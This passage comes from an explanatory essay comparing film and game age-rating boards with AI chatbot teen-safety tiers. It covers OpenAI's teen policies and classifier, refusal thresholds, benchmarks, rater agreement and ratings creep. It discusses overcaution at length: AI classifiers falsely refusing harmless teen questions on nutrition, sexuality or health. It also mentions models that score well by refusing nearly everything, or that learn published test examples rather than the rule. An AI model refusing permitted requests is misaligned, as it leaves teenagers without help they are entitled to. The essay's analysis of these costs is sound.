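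Large technology companies also faced political pressure. Shortly before the principles appeared, 42 state attorneys general jointly urged them to protect children and vulnerable users better, CDO Magazine reported.

The August 2026 ban on implying feelings or consciousness shows how experts can draw a line before there is much evidence. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told the Associated Press that her team had identified "the hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model (Fortune, 2026). The team reasoned about what might cause attachment and barred those things. That is a sensible way to start, since waiting for long studies would leave today's teenagers without the protection. But it gives the rule weaker support than a study comparing teenagers who use a chatbot with those cues to teenagers who use one without them.

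OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) also names as advisers an expert council on well-being, a network of physicians, the American Federation of Teachers and Moonshot, a group that works to prevent online violence. Experts like these can say whether advice on fasting is dangerous or which response is likely to help a teenager in distress, but they have no special authority over how much freedom a teenager should give up for a small reduction in risk. Even a rule that puts safety first can leave open how unlikely a danger must be before the model may answer.

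OpenAI also applies one set of principles to everyone from 13 to 17, whereas the BBFC has a line at 15 and PEGI, the European games board, has one at 16. If younger teenagers need more protection, as Evans suggested, a single tier will be too loose for some thirteen-year-olds or too strict for some seventeen-year-olds.

### From a written line to a classifier

Even a well-chosen line has to become something a program can apply. Suppose a policy forbids content that promotes extreme dieting, and a fifteen-year-old swimmer asks how many calories she should eat during heavy training. A nutritionist would want to answer, but a classifier that has learned to associate teenagers, calories and body weight with eating disorders may block the question.

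OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or "overly broad filtering". To help other developers, OpenAI published six policies, on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about media, and everyone.ai, a child-development organisation, helped decide what the policies should cover and refine the borderline cases.

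The policies work with gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that OpenAI built to serve as a classifier. A developer gives it the policy and the text to classify. OpenAI explains that the model returns a decision about where the text falls, with its reasoning, and the developer decides what to do with that. An ordinary classifier learns a category from many labelled examples, so moving its line may require new examples and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can move the line by rewriting the policy. For the swimmer, the developer might add that questions about eating enough for sport are allowed.

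A small change to a policy's wording can have unintended effects. For example, a sentence added to help swimmers might also let through a request for a starvation diet from someone who mentions running. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* therefore includes a small validation set for each policy and instructs developers to run it before releasing any change. Developers can use these sets to see which decisions changed, but not to confirm that the original labels were right. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them, so two products that begin with the same policy may end up with different lines.

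The main model needs adjusting as well. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI built its under-18 rules into the later stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. When the system knows or predicts that a user is a teenager, the model should apply the stricter rules itself, with separate safeguards as a further layer.

### How bad is a miss?

Where a classifier gives a score, the tier's owner must also decide how many false refusals to accept for each miss prevented. Suppose a teen tier receives 1,000 requests, and 50 of them are above the line.

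| Blocking threshold | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Low (blocks more) | 5 | 95 |
| High (blocks less) | 15 | 19 |

The low threshold prevents 10 misses but causes 76 more false refusals. If one false refusal does 1 unit of harm and one miss does *r* units, the total harm is 5*r* + 95 at the low threshold and 15*r* + 19 at the high one. These are equal when 10*r* = 76, or *r* = 7.6, so the low threshold is better only if a miss is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false refusal.

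Testing can supply every number in the table, but someone has to choose *r* by comparing a teenager who gets instructions for a dangerous fast with a teenager who can't get help with a biology assignment. Experts can describe what is likely to happen to each of them, and members of the public can say in a consultation how much each outcome matters. The weight is a value judgment, and the tier's owner can publish it so that parents, doctors and teenagers can dispute it directly. A company might say that it will accept up to ten false refusals to prevent one miss on eating disorders, but only three to prevent one on mild swearing. With the error counts above, it would use the low threshold for eating disorders and the high one for swearing.

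The answer also depends on how common the forbidden requests are. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates but only 50 in every 10,000 requests are above the line, the misses stay at 5 and 15, while the false refusals rise to 995 and 199. The stricter threshold now adds 79.6 false refusals for each miss it prevents, instead of 7.6. A company that chose its threshold on a test set full of difficult requests could therefore block far more ordinary homework questions than it intended. It should estimate both errors on a sample of normal use before choosing a threshold.

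The company doesn't have to choose between the two thresholds for every request. In the first example, 86 requests have scores between them, 10 above the line and 76 below it. The company could send only these to a slower, more careful classifier. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard does especially well on nuanced subjects and where speed matters less than a well-explained decision. The company could also have the model give a limited answer, such as general advice on nutrition for athletes without a calorie target.

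OpenAI has started to publish test results for its teen rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), these rules set stricter thresholds than the adult ones for sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The tests use some of OpenAI's hardest examples from real use, including attempts to get round the rules. A score of 1 would mean every answer met the teen standard.

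| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

Eating disorders were the weakest category for both models. OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how often such failures happen in normal use, because it chose difficult cases. It also says that none of the differences from the GPT-5.5 models was statistically significant. A rise from 0.635 to 0.808 would normally be significant unless there were few test cases, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real difference. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, most in eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

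The under-18 results in both documents show how well the models follow the teen rules, but not how often they refuse teenagers' harmless questions. A model that refused nearly everything might therefore score very well. For users in general, OpenAI measures both, and it found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. A teen tier needs both measurements too, because its stricter thresholds make false refusals more likely.

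### What a strict line costs

False refusals matter most where teenagers have few other places to ask. ITIF points out that many young people use chatbots to talk privately about sexuality, relationships or health. Citing Stanford, it says one in eight adolescents uses them for mental-health advice. It worries that vague legal duties to prevent "harm" will push companies to block useful material on suicide, eating disorders and sexuality to avoid lawsuits. It also asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as a "sexual conversation". Policy writers can settle that in one sentence, but if they don't, it will depend on how the classifier happens to label such conversations. ITIF gives no figures on how often chatbots wrongly refuse these questions, so the size of the risk is unclear.

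Richardson and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, tested seven web filters by simulating teenagers' searches. At their least restrictive settings, the filters blocked an average of 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. The most restrictive settings raised those averages to 91% and 24%, blocking far more health information but only slightly more pornography.

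The errors were also concentrated in certain topics, which the average did not show. Even at the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked about a tenth of the health sites that came up for some searches about sexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay". Today's language models understand context far better than those filters did, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current chatbot's error rate. But the same pattern could recur, and an average rate of false refusals would not show it. Companies should report the rate separately for sexual health, sexuality and mental health.

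A strict line may also make the forbidden material more attractive. Bushman and Stack (1996), in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, tested whether warning labels put people off violent television or drew them to it. Students read descriptions of programmes, with or without a warning, and said how much they wanted to watch them. Warnings increased their interest in the violent programmes, and a warning from an authority such as the US Surgeon General increased it more.

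Those participants were older than most users of a teen tier. In *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth*, Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009) showed descriptions of invented video games with different PEGI labels to 310 children and teenagers, in groups aged 7 to 8, 12 to 13 and 16 to 17. The participants rated how much they wanted to play each game. Restrictive age labels and violence labels made the games more attractive to every age group.

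Both experiments measured what people said they wanted after reading a description. They did not measure whether a label leads a child to obtain a game when a shop or parent refuses. A label can increase the desire for something and still reduce access to it, so these results do not show that age ratings fail overall. A chatbot also differs from a shelf of games because it need not show teenagers a list of what adults can get. Telling a teenager "you are too young for this" resembles a restrictive label. Answering the acceptable part of the question and briefly saying what has been left out may draw less attention to the forbidden part. Researchers could easily test this by giving teenagers different wordings of the same refusal and counting how many try again. OpenAI should not hide the restriction altogether, since it has promised teenagers clear expectations in its own principles.

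### Testing models by the user's age

Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of tests with a scoring method) to see how models treat young users. These researchers also had to decide where to put the lines, and have mostly relied on stages of child development.

Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) wrote separate tests for children aged 7 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17 in *Safe-Child-LLM*. They tested leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and found what they call critical safety deficiencies in conversations with children. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three age bands, 0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18, to test 47 models. Models that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on age-appropriateness, with a correlation of −0.48. This moderate correlation does not prove that making a chatbot more engaging makes it less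 suitable for children, but it gives companies a reason to retest a teen tier after such a change. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* is more informative about how to set up a tier. It covers ages 7 to 11 and ten categories of question. Another language model grades the answers from 1 to 5, using criteria from developmental psychology. The researchers tested each model with no sign of the user's age, with hints that a child was asking, and with the age stated explicitly. Hints improved the scores by 8.6 to 46.8%, and stating the age improved them by a further 9.9 to 30.4%. The models could therefore adapt somewhat from hints, but they did much better when the prompt stated the child's age. An age gate that mistakes a child for an adult can make the answers worse even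 if the company has trained the model well.

The scores also varied between languages and between countries. National differences in ratings have their own causes, but a company cannot assume that a line tested in English will hold elsewhere. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) built a benchmark for Chinese teenagers, with single questions and longer conversations, and tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download. Even the leading models gave some answers bad enough for a negative score. AI tools helped write the scenarios, researchers reviewed them, and a language model judged the replies. The benchmark uses no real teenagers' conversations, and the researchers warn that a good score does not show that a model is suitable for teenagers to use unsupervised.

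A language model used as a judge applies the line its instructions describe. If those instructions come only from developmental psychologists, the benchmark measures agreement with them. A company that wants to know whether its tier matches parents' views would need parents to rate the same answers. It would also need finer age bands than those in Safe-Child-LLM and SproutBench, which both put 13- and 17-year-olds in the same group.

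## Do boards give similar works the same rating?

A rating is much less useful to parents if similar films can get different ratings, and teenagers have the same problem if a chatbot answers a question one day and refuses a nearly identical one the next. The cleanest way to test a board's consistency would be to have two of its panels rate the same film. Outside researchers have instead asked parents to rate works that a board had already rated, or played games and checked whether the box listed the content they found.

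### Parents as a second opinion

*A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* (Walsh and Gentile, 2001) compared American ratings with the judgements of 48 parents or grandparents and seven child-development professionals. These 55 adults rated 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games from 1997 to 1999. They each had five hours of training, and at least five of them independently scored each work for violence, language, sexual content and suitability for three age groups. The researchers averaged the scores and converted them into a green light (suitable), a yellow light (caution) or a red light (not recommended).

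| Official rating | Age group judged | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G film | 3–7 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| PG film | 8–12 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| TV-PG programme | 8–12 | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| E game | 8–12 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| PG-13 film | 13–17 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| TV-14 programme | 13–17 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| T game | 13–17 | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| R film | 13–17 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| M game | 13–17 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

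The parents largely agreed with the industries about what was unsuitable for children, but found the ratings for younger audiences too lenient. Walsh and Gentile concluded that the whole approach needed an overhaul. Their test was severe, though, because it counted the film system as fully valid only if every PG-13 film got a green light for teenagers. PG-13 is itself a warning to parents, so a yellow light is close to what the rating means, and only 8% of those films got a red light. The television result is harder to excuse, since half the TV-14 programmes got a red light for an age group mostly over 14.

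The table also shows that similar labels meant different things in different media. For children aged 8 to 12, parents gave a red light to 8% of PG films but 38% of TV-PG programmes. A parent who used her knowledge of one label to judge the other would often have been wrong. Parents could make the same mistake with AI products, because two companies that both advertise a "teen" setting don't have to restrict the same content.

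The raters had answered a newspaper advertisement, and 35 of the 55 had studied child development or worked with children, so they may have been stricter than most parents. To check this, the researchers asked a random sample of 600 parents about the panel's ratings, and 87% agreed. But those parents were responding to ratings they had already been given, and it is easier to agree with a rating than to arrive at the same one independently.

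The raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with one another, which the researchers considered sufficient. A rank correlation shows whether people put works in a similar order, from mildest to strongest, but not whether they use the same cutoff between ratings. If one parent scored every film one point more strictly than another, their correlation would be a perfect 1, yet they could disagree about every film near the cutoff.

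Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* reports that only 5 to 6% of parents in a later national survey by Gentile called the film, game or television ratings "always accurate", though few parents would call anything always accurate. A rating can help most families without suiting all of them, so Gentile goes too far when he argues that every age-based rating must be invalid if parents disagree about the age at which content becomes acceptable. But his argument does explain why careful raters following the same instructions may disagree.

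### Content missing from the box

Kimberly Thompson and Kevin Haninger of Harvard played games and checked whether the ESRB's content descriptors matched what they saw. They did not address which ages the games suited. Their 2001 study sampled 55 of the 672 console games rated E, for everyone, CBS News reported. Of the 32 sampled games without a violence descriptor, 14 contained violence.

The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Arthur Pober, the ESRB's president, disputed the study's definition of violence. The board's definition allowed "minimal violence" in an E game, so it may have left some violence unlabelled on purpose. If so, the study found a difference over how much violence needs a label, and the board could still have labelled similar games alike.

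Haninger and Thompson (2004) covered more kinds of content in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*. They listed all 396 console titles rated T by April 2001 and played a random sample of 81 for at least an hour each.

| Content | Games in which the researchers saw it | Games in which it matched a descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 |
| Blood | 34 | 22 |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 |
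| Profanity | 22 | 14 |
| Alcohol, tobacco or other drugs | 12 | 1 |

The researchers found 51 instances of content that could have justified a descriptor but had none, in 39 games, or 48% of the sample. They found only seven descriptors for content they did not see, and that content may have appeared after the first hour. A descriptor on the box was therefore good evidence that the game contained the material, but its absence was poor evidence that the game was free of it. The researchers probably missed some unlabelled content too, because an hour covers only part of most games.

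The researchers saw alcohol, tobacco or drugs in 15% of the games they played, but only 2% of all T-rated titles carried a descriptor for such content. This suggests a systematic gap, since random errors by raters would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided difference. The ESRB probably either set a high threshold for this descriptor or did not learn of the content.

In 2006 the Harvard group studied games rated M, playing a random quarter of the 147 titles available for then-current consoles (Harvard University, 2006). They found 45 instances of unlabelled content in 29 games, 81% of the sample, according to HealthDay's *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content*. M games have more blood, swearing and drug use, which gives a board more chances to leave something out, so this result does not show that the ESRB labelled M games less carefully than T games.

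All three studies are about twenty years old and provide little evidence of how accurate the ESRB is now, but their method suits AI tiers well. A company that publishes descriptors for a teen tier should say what a missing descriptor means, because "we tested for gambling and found none" is much more useful to a parent than no mention of gambling. The omission might mean only that the company considered the gambling too mild to list, or never tested for it.

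### How much agreement is luck?

The percentage of works on which raters agree can overstate how consistent they are, because two people rating at random would sometimes agree. Suppose two raters sort the same 100 works into a lower and a higher age category. They agree on 80, and each puts 70 in the lower category.

| | Rater B: lower | Rater B: higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: lower** | 60 | 10 |
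| **Rater A: higher** | 10 | 20 |

If each rater assigned those categories at random, both would choose the lower one for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of works and the higher one for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.52 counts as "moderate". The table shows that the two raters agreed on only half of the 40 works that at least one of them put in the higher category.

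The correction for chance agreement matters more when one category is rare, as content over the limit usually is in ordinary chatbot use. Suppose two people label 100 replies, each marks five as too strong for a teenager, and they agree on 92 of the 100. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. A company could truthfully advertise 92% agreement even though its two labellers agreed on only one of the nine replies that either of them marked as too strong.

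Plain kappa also counts every disagreement equally, so with five film categories, a G against an NC-17 would count no more than a PG against a PG-13. Weighted kappa penalises wider gaps more heavily, so it suits a system with several tiers.

### Balatro and the football games

*Balatro* is a computer card game by an anonymous developer, LocalThunk. Players score points by making poker hands, but they cannot bet real money or buy anything in the game. PEGI rated it 3, then raised the rating to 18 soon after the game's release in February 2024, according to The Verge Today's *Balatro pegi rating appeal*.

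The 18 came from a rule PEGI had adopted in 2020. Ask About Games' *PEGI Rating For Gambling Descriptor Is Now Always 18+* (2021) explains that any new game that encouraged or taught gambling would now get an 18. PEGI's *What do the labels mean?* says the rule covered games of chance normally found in casinos or gambling halls, which include poker. In a written explanation printed in PocketGamer.biz's *Balatro rated 18+ by PEGI as developer critiques rating system*, PEGI noted that *Balatro* lists the poker hands, explains which cards make each one and teaches which hands score more. Players could use that knowledge in a real game of poker.

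All of this was accurate, and PEGI had applied its rule correctly. But the rule did not depend on whether a child could lose money. EA Sports FC, a series of football games, sells packs of virtual cards for real money without showing buyers what they will get. PEGI calls such purchases "paid random items", and players usually call them loot boxes. The packs do not resemble a casino game, so the series kept its rating of 3. LocalThunk joked that he should add loot boxes and real gambling to *Balatro* to lower its rating to 3 as well.

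A game's release date could also decide its rating. *51 Worldwide Games*, an older collection with gambling content, stayed at 12 because PEGI did not apply the 2020 rule to games already on sale. PEGI did not want shops to stock the same game for two consoles with different ratings, according to PC Gamer's *PEGI digs its heels in over Balatro's 18+ rating*. This kept the rating the same across copies of one game, but old and new games with the same content could be rated differently. The farming game *Stardew Valley*, which includes blackjack and slot machines, had been at 12 since 2020. Germany's separate board gave *Balatro* a 12 in 2024.

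The publisher of *Balatro*'s physical edition appealed, and in February 2025 PEGI's Complaints Board lowered the game's rating from 18 to 12. The board said that although the game explained poker hands, it had "mitigating fantastical elements" (Kerr, 2025, *Balatro's contentious PEGI 18 rating has been amended*). It also lowered the rating of *Luck Be a Landlord*, a game about a slot machine, from 18 to 12 because the game taught no specific gambling skills that players could use elsewhere.

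These decisions are hard to reconcile with two earlier ones in PEGI's list of cases. In 2022 the publisher of the text adventures *80 Days* and *Overboard!* argued that the rule did not apply to their gambling scenes because of the context. The board kept the 18 because the content taught the rules of a game that people can play in casinos. In 2021 it had rejected an appeal over an execution-style killing in *Ruined King* because context "is not a factor" in applying a criterion. A fantastical setting is surely part of a game's context. There may be a good reason why it helped *Balatro* when the story did not help *80 Days*, but the board does not give one in its brief explanations.

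PEGI responded to the *Balatro* appeal by promising finer gambling criteria, which would allow some games a 12 and give simulations of typical casino gambling an 18. After PEGI announced wider reforms in March 2026, the law firm Reed Smith (2026) noted that the finer criteria did not appear to have been published. By June the gambling criteria had undergone "a complete overhaul", according to Better Internet for Kids' notes, *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026).

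PEGI also dealt with LocalThunk's complaint about the football games. Its new criteria, which include a default 16 for paid random items, took effect for newly submitted games on 1 June (PEGI, 2026). In October, PEGI began raising the ratings of existing digital-only games with such items from 3, 7 or 12 to 16, including *Pokémon Go*, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). The latest football game, *FC 27*, got a 16. Kicevski (2026), in *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16*, noted that *FC 25* still had a 3, although PEGI listed paid random items for that game too.

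PEGI left the ratings of some older games unchanged because games sold on disc have a limited lifespan. It saw little point in re-rating an old football game when a new one was about to replace it. This saves work, but a parent comparing the two boxes could reasonably conclude that the older game was much more suitable for a small child.

The new rule is more consistent than the old one, but that does not show that 16 is the right age. PEGI chose 16 even though, according to the June notes, academics had pointed out a lack of hard evidence that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling.

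### Rules and judgement

*Balatro* got its 18 rating from a rule and its 12 from judgement, and each method failed in a predictable way. A rule is easy to apply consistently, since two people counting strong swear words in a film should get the same total, and the producer can count them before submitting the film. But the count doesn't measure how cruel a scene is. A writer can also use exactly the permitted number, so the rule may change the script without making the film any gentler.

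PEGI's new rules on daily play could be open to similar tactics. Under the criteria VGC describes, a game that rewards players for coming back gets at least a 7, and one that punishes them for staying away gets a 12. If a game takes ten coins from anyone who misses a day, its developer could instead lower every player's income by ten coins a day and offer a ten-coin daily bonus. A child would feel much the same pressure to log in, but the developer could argue for the lower rating.

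Boards sometimes want developers to redesign their games to earn a lower rating. Germany's board allows a lower rating for games that have spending turned off by default. According to Better Internet for Kids, only one game earned a lower rating this way in two years. Publishers evidently thought the lower rating was worth less than the sales they would lose, so a company or regulator should not assume a well-designed rule will change products.

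Raters who use judgement can consider what a word count or checklist leaves out, but their ratings depend more on who is judging. For example, CARA's raters and its Appeals Board differed sharply over the same brief nudity in *Asteroid City*.

CARA's rule on sexual swear words combines a fixed count with the raters' judgment. The count determines the rating in ordinary cases, but a two-thirds majority of the raters can vote for a lower rating in unusual ones, without an appeal. PEGI's gambling rule didn't let its examiners make such exceptions, so *Balatro* kept its 18 rating for about a year until an appeal succeeded.

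An AI company could use a similar arrangement for the requests its reviewers examine. The written rule would apply by default, and reviewers could overrule it by a large majority if they recorded why. The company should count how often they do. If reviewers overrule the gambling rule once in 1,000 cases, the rule is probably working, but if they overrule it in a third of cases, the company should rewrite it.

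### When labellers and classifiers disagree

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot whether a flush beats a straight, and the teen policy forbids "content that teaches gambling". One labeller blocks the answer because poker is a gambling game. Another allows it because the teenager may not be playing for money. If a company trains a classifier on both labels, the classifier may treat card questions unpredictably. If it instead uses the majority vote of five labellers, a three-to-two decision is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. The company should therefore keep the individual labels.

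The company also needs to find out why its labellers disagree, because the remedy depends on the cause. It can show each person some of the same replies again a few weeks later. Labellers who contradict their own earlier decisions may be tired, careless or unsure what the policy means. If two people each stick to opposite answers, they probably read the policy differently or disagree about what a teenager should see. A clearer policy can settle differences in reading, but if they disagree about what a teenager should see, someone has to choose, and more training would only hide that choice.

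Two classifiers can also disagree when both are working as designed. Google's default filter graded the likelihood of harm and Microsoft's graded its severity, so a developer who moved a teen product from one to the other might unintentionally change what content the product allows. The developer could find out which decisions would change by running both filters on the same reference set before switching.

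A classifier that works from a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is more like a rater exercising judgement than a program that counts words, so it may give a different decision when someone rewords a request or runs the same one again. To test this, a company could take 500 borderline requests, write five versions of each with the same meaning, run every version ten times and count how many of the 500 get more than one decision. The company can run these 25,000 checks automatically, whereas no film board could afford to assemble fifty panels for one film.

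High agreement between two classifiers can be misleading, because classifiers trained on the same labels may repeat the same mistakes. If both learned from labellers who followed PEGI's 2020 rule, for example, both would block the question about the flush every time. A company should compare its classifiers with new human judgements as well as with each other, and report kappa alongside the number of replies that both the people and the classifier placed above the line.

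### Borderline examples and written reasons

Labellers and classifiers need decided cases as well as a policy, and borderline cases are the most useful. For a teen tier, these could include explaining the odds of winning a lottery for a maths assignment, or running a pretend casino in which a teenager bets imaginary coins, because reasonable people could disagree about them. A case in which a fourteen-year-old asks for help opening a betting account is less useful, because everyone already knows the model should refuse.

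PEGI's published list of cases shows both why such decisions are useful and why leaving out the reasons is a problem. The list has 37 rating disputes from 2004 to 2022. PEGI changed the rating in 14 of the 18 cases up to 2009, but in only 6 of the 19 after that. It forwards decisions to its Experts Group, which corrects the criteria so that the same mistake does not recur, and PEGI says this has reduced the number of cases. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with publishers bringing weaker cases or the board becoming less willing to change ratings. The list also covers only disputed ratings.

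Many entries give only the result. In 2007 PEGI lowered one publisher's Scrabble game from 12 to 3, and in 2009 it lowered another publisher's from 16 to 12, which left the two games with ratings nine years apart. There may have been a sound reason, such as a difference in the words they contained, but the list doesn't give one. A publisher preparing a third version could not tell which decision to follow.

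A useful written reason would state the deciding facts, the relevant part of the policy and what change would have reversed the result. For the question about the flush, a company might write: "Allowed, because explaining the rules of a card game does not help the user stake money. Block if the user asks how to join a real-money game." A labeller could apply that to a question about blackjack, and a developer could add it to a classifier's instructions.

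Later reviewers should have to follow such decisions or explain in writing why they did not. CARA instead warns its Appeals Board that comparisons with similar films can mislead. This lets CARA follow changes in parents' views, but makes it harder to demand that similar films be treated alike. An AI company can keep some of that flexibility by letting reviewers overturn an old decision if they then recheck every case that relied on it. Otherwise it will end up with inconsistent ratings like those of *FC 25* and *FC 27*.

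Rechecking old cases requires detailed records. When PEGI introduced its rules on pressure to keep playing, it could not tell which existing games contained such features, because it had never stored that information. It could find games with loot boxes much more easily, because publishers had been required to disclose them since 2020, according to Osborne Clarke. A company that stores only "allowed" or "blocked" for each test reply will have the same difficulty when it adds a rule. It should also keep the reply, the conversation around it and each labeller's reasons.

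Publishing every borderline example would help people get around a tier's limits, and would let a company train its model to pass those examples without improving elsewhere. The company could publish enough examples for parents and developers to understand each tier's limits, and keep a second set private for testing. Both sets should follow the same written reasons, so that if a model does well on the published examples and badly on the private ones, testers can tell that it has learned the examples better than the rule.

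## Do categories grow more permissive over time?

A board can rate similar films consistently in any given year and still let its categories loosen over twenty years. A parent who remembers the PG-13 films of her teens would then misjudge the ones her daughter watches. Researchers who have looked for this loosening, known as ratings creep, in American films mostly agree that it happened with violence. The evidence for sex and swearing is weaker, and boards have become stricter about some things, such as racist language.

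### Counting the violence

Thompson and Yokota (2004) needed a measure of film content that did not come from CARA, so in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* they used two websites that describe films for parents. Kids-in-Mind scores violence, sex and profanity separately, and Screen It! reports on 15 kinds of content. They compared this information with CARA's ratings of 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003, according to Esensten in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*.

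Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* reports that violence increased in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and swearing in PG-13 and R films. Thompson and Yokota concluded that some PG-13 films of 2003 might have received an R in 1992.

Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, covered a much longer period, from 1950 to 2006. They coded how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films, including films from before ratings began in 1968. Both became more explicit after 1968, but only violence showed ratings creep. R films became more violent, and films that would once have been rated R were increasingly rated PG-13. Sex became more explicit than before 1968 only in R films, so the boundary between PG-13 and R seems not to have shifted for sex.

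That conflicts with the Harvard finding that sexual content rose in PG and PG-13 films, but the two groups measured different things. A film can contain more kissing and innuendo without becoming more explicit, and the most popular films may not follow the same trend as the rest.

For *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues sampled half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 films in total, and divided them into five-minute segments. In the films since 1985, the first full year of PG-13, coders marked every segment in which someone fired a gun and hit a living target. The researchers did not tell the coders a film's year or rating, though the coders could guess the decade from details such as cars and haircuts. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

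R films averaged 2.15 of these segments an hour, with no trend over the period. G and PG films averaged 1.26, with a slight decline. PG-13 films began with about as little gun violence as G and PG films, but from 2009 they had at least as much as R films.

The size of the increase is less certain. Bushman and colleagues wrote in their summary that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, but a follow-up by the same research centre, *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, described the earlier result as "more than doubled". The PG-13 rate was close to zero in the first two years, so any multiple depends heavily on the starting point. The comparison with R films avoids this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films* reports that the increase continued through 2015.

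Counting shootings does not measure how gruesome they are. The follow-up describes the violence in PG-13 films as extensive but largely bloodless, and more likely than in R films to involve comic-book characters. CARA's PG-13 rule targets violence that is realistic and also extreme or persistent, so a long, bloodless battle between superheroes can comply. Bushman and colleagues therefore showed that PG-13 films came to contain much more shooting, which matters to parents who object to guns, but not that CARA had relaxed its written rule.

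### What the industry and the critics replied

Jack Valenti, who created the American rating system and still ran the Motion Picture Association in 2004, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" and told Esensten that it ignored changes in society. *Midnight Cowboy*, rated X in 1969, won the Academy Award for best picture. Valenti said that what people found grossly offensive then had become less offensive. The association responded similarly to Bushman's study nine years later. Its spokeswoman said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find* (2013) that the ratings reflect parents' standards and do not set them.

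CARA tries to predict what parents think, so it should change its standards when parents' views change. A board that still applied its 1968 standards in 2004 would have misled parents. But Valenti's argument also implies that parents would agree with the newer ratings, and researchers can test whether they do.

Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, showed 610 American parents four 90-second clips of gun violence without blood or suffering. Half the parents saw violence that seemed justified, such as the father's in *Taken*, and half saw less justified violence. Even a fairly permissive parent, aged 40 with a 14-year-old child, thought the justified violence suitable from about age 15 and the less justified from about 16. Only parents who went to the cinema very often accepted ages near 13.

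These results suggest that CARA is more lenient on gun violence than most parents. They are not conclusive, because parents who see only the shooting may be stricter than parents who see the whole film, and PG-13 is itself a warning. Joan Graves, then head of the ratings board, said the criticism did not come from parents, who objected more often to language and sex. According to SHOOTonline's *MPAA defends movie ratings system after study finds increased gun violence*, she agreed that films contained more violence but said effects-heavy films had introduced a less realistic kind.

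The film reviewer SDG gave the most detailed criticism of the Harvard study in *Ratings Creep?*. SDG thought ratings creep was probably real but found the study's evidence for it unconvincing. Thompson had compared *The Santa Clause*, a PG film from 1994, with its 2002 sequel, which was rated G although she considered it more violent. SDG pointed out that Santa apparently dies in the first film after falling off a roof, and that the film has swearing, risqué jokes and a painful divorce. Thompson also compared *Forrest Gump*, a tragicomedy, with *Minority Report*, a science-fiction thriller. Different pairs could support the opposite conclusion.

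SDG's doubts about the data are more serious. Screen It! acknowledged that, at readers' request, it recorded religious profanity more carefully than when it started. Its later reviews would list more swearing even if films had not changed. Thompson and Yokota found that the two websites' scores correlated well, but both sites could have become more thorough together. The objection is strongest for swearing, and it does not explain the similar trend in violence that Nalkur and Bushman found with their own coders.

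SDG also questioned whether the limit on the harshest swear word had loosened. Another critic, Nell Minow, had noticed a second use in *About a Boy*, a PG-13 film from 2002, and took it as a sign that the limit was slipping. But *Adventures in Babysitting* was rated PG-13 in 1987 with two uses, and *Big* was rated PG the following year with the word in it. CARA has made exceptions for decades, and a PG film could no longer include the word at all.

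### Films that moved up

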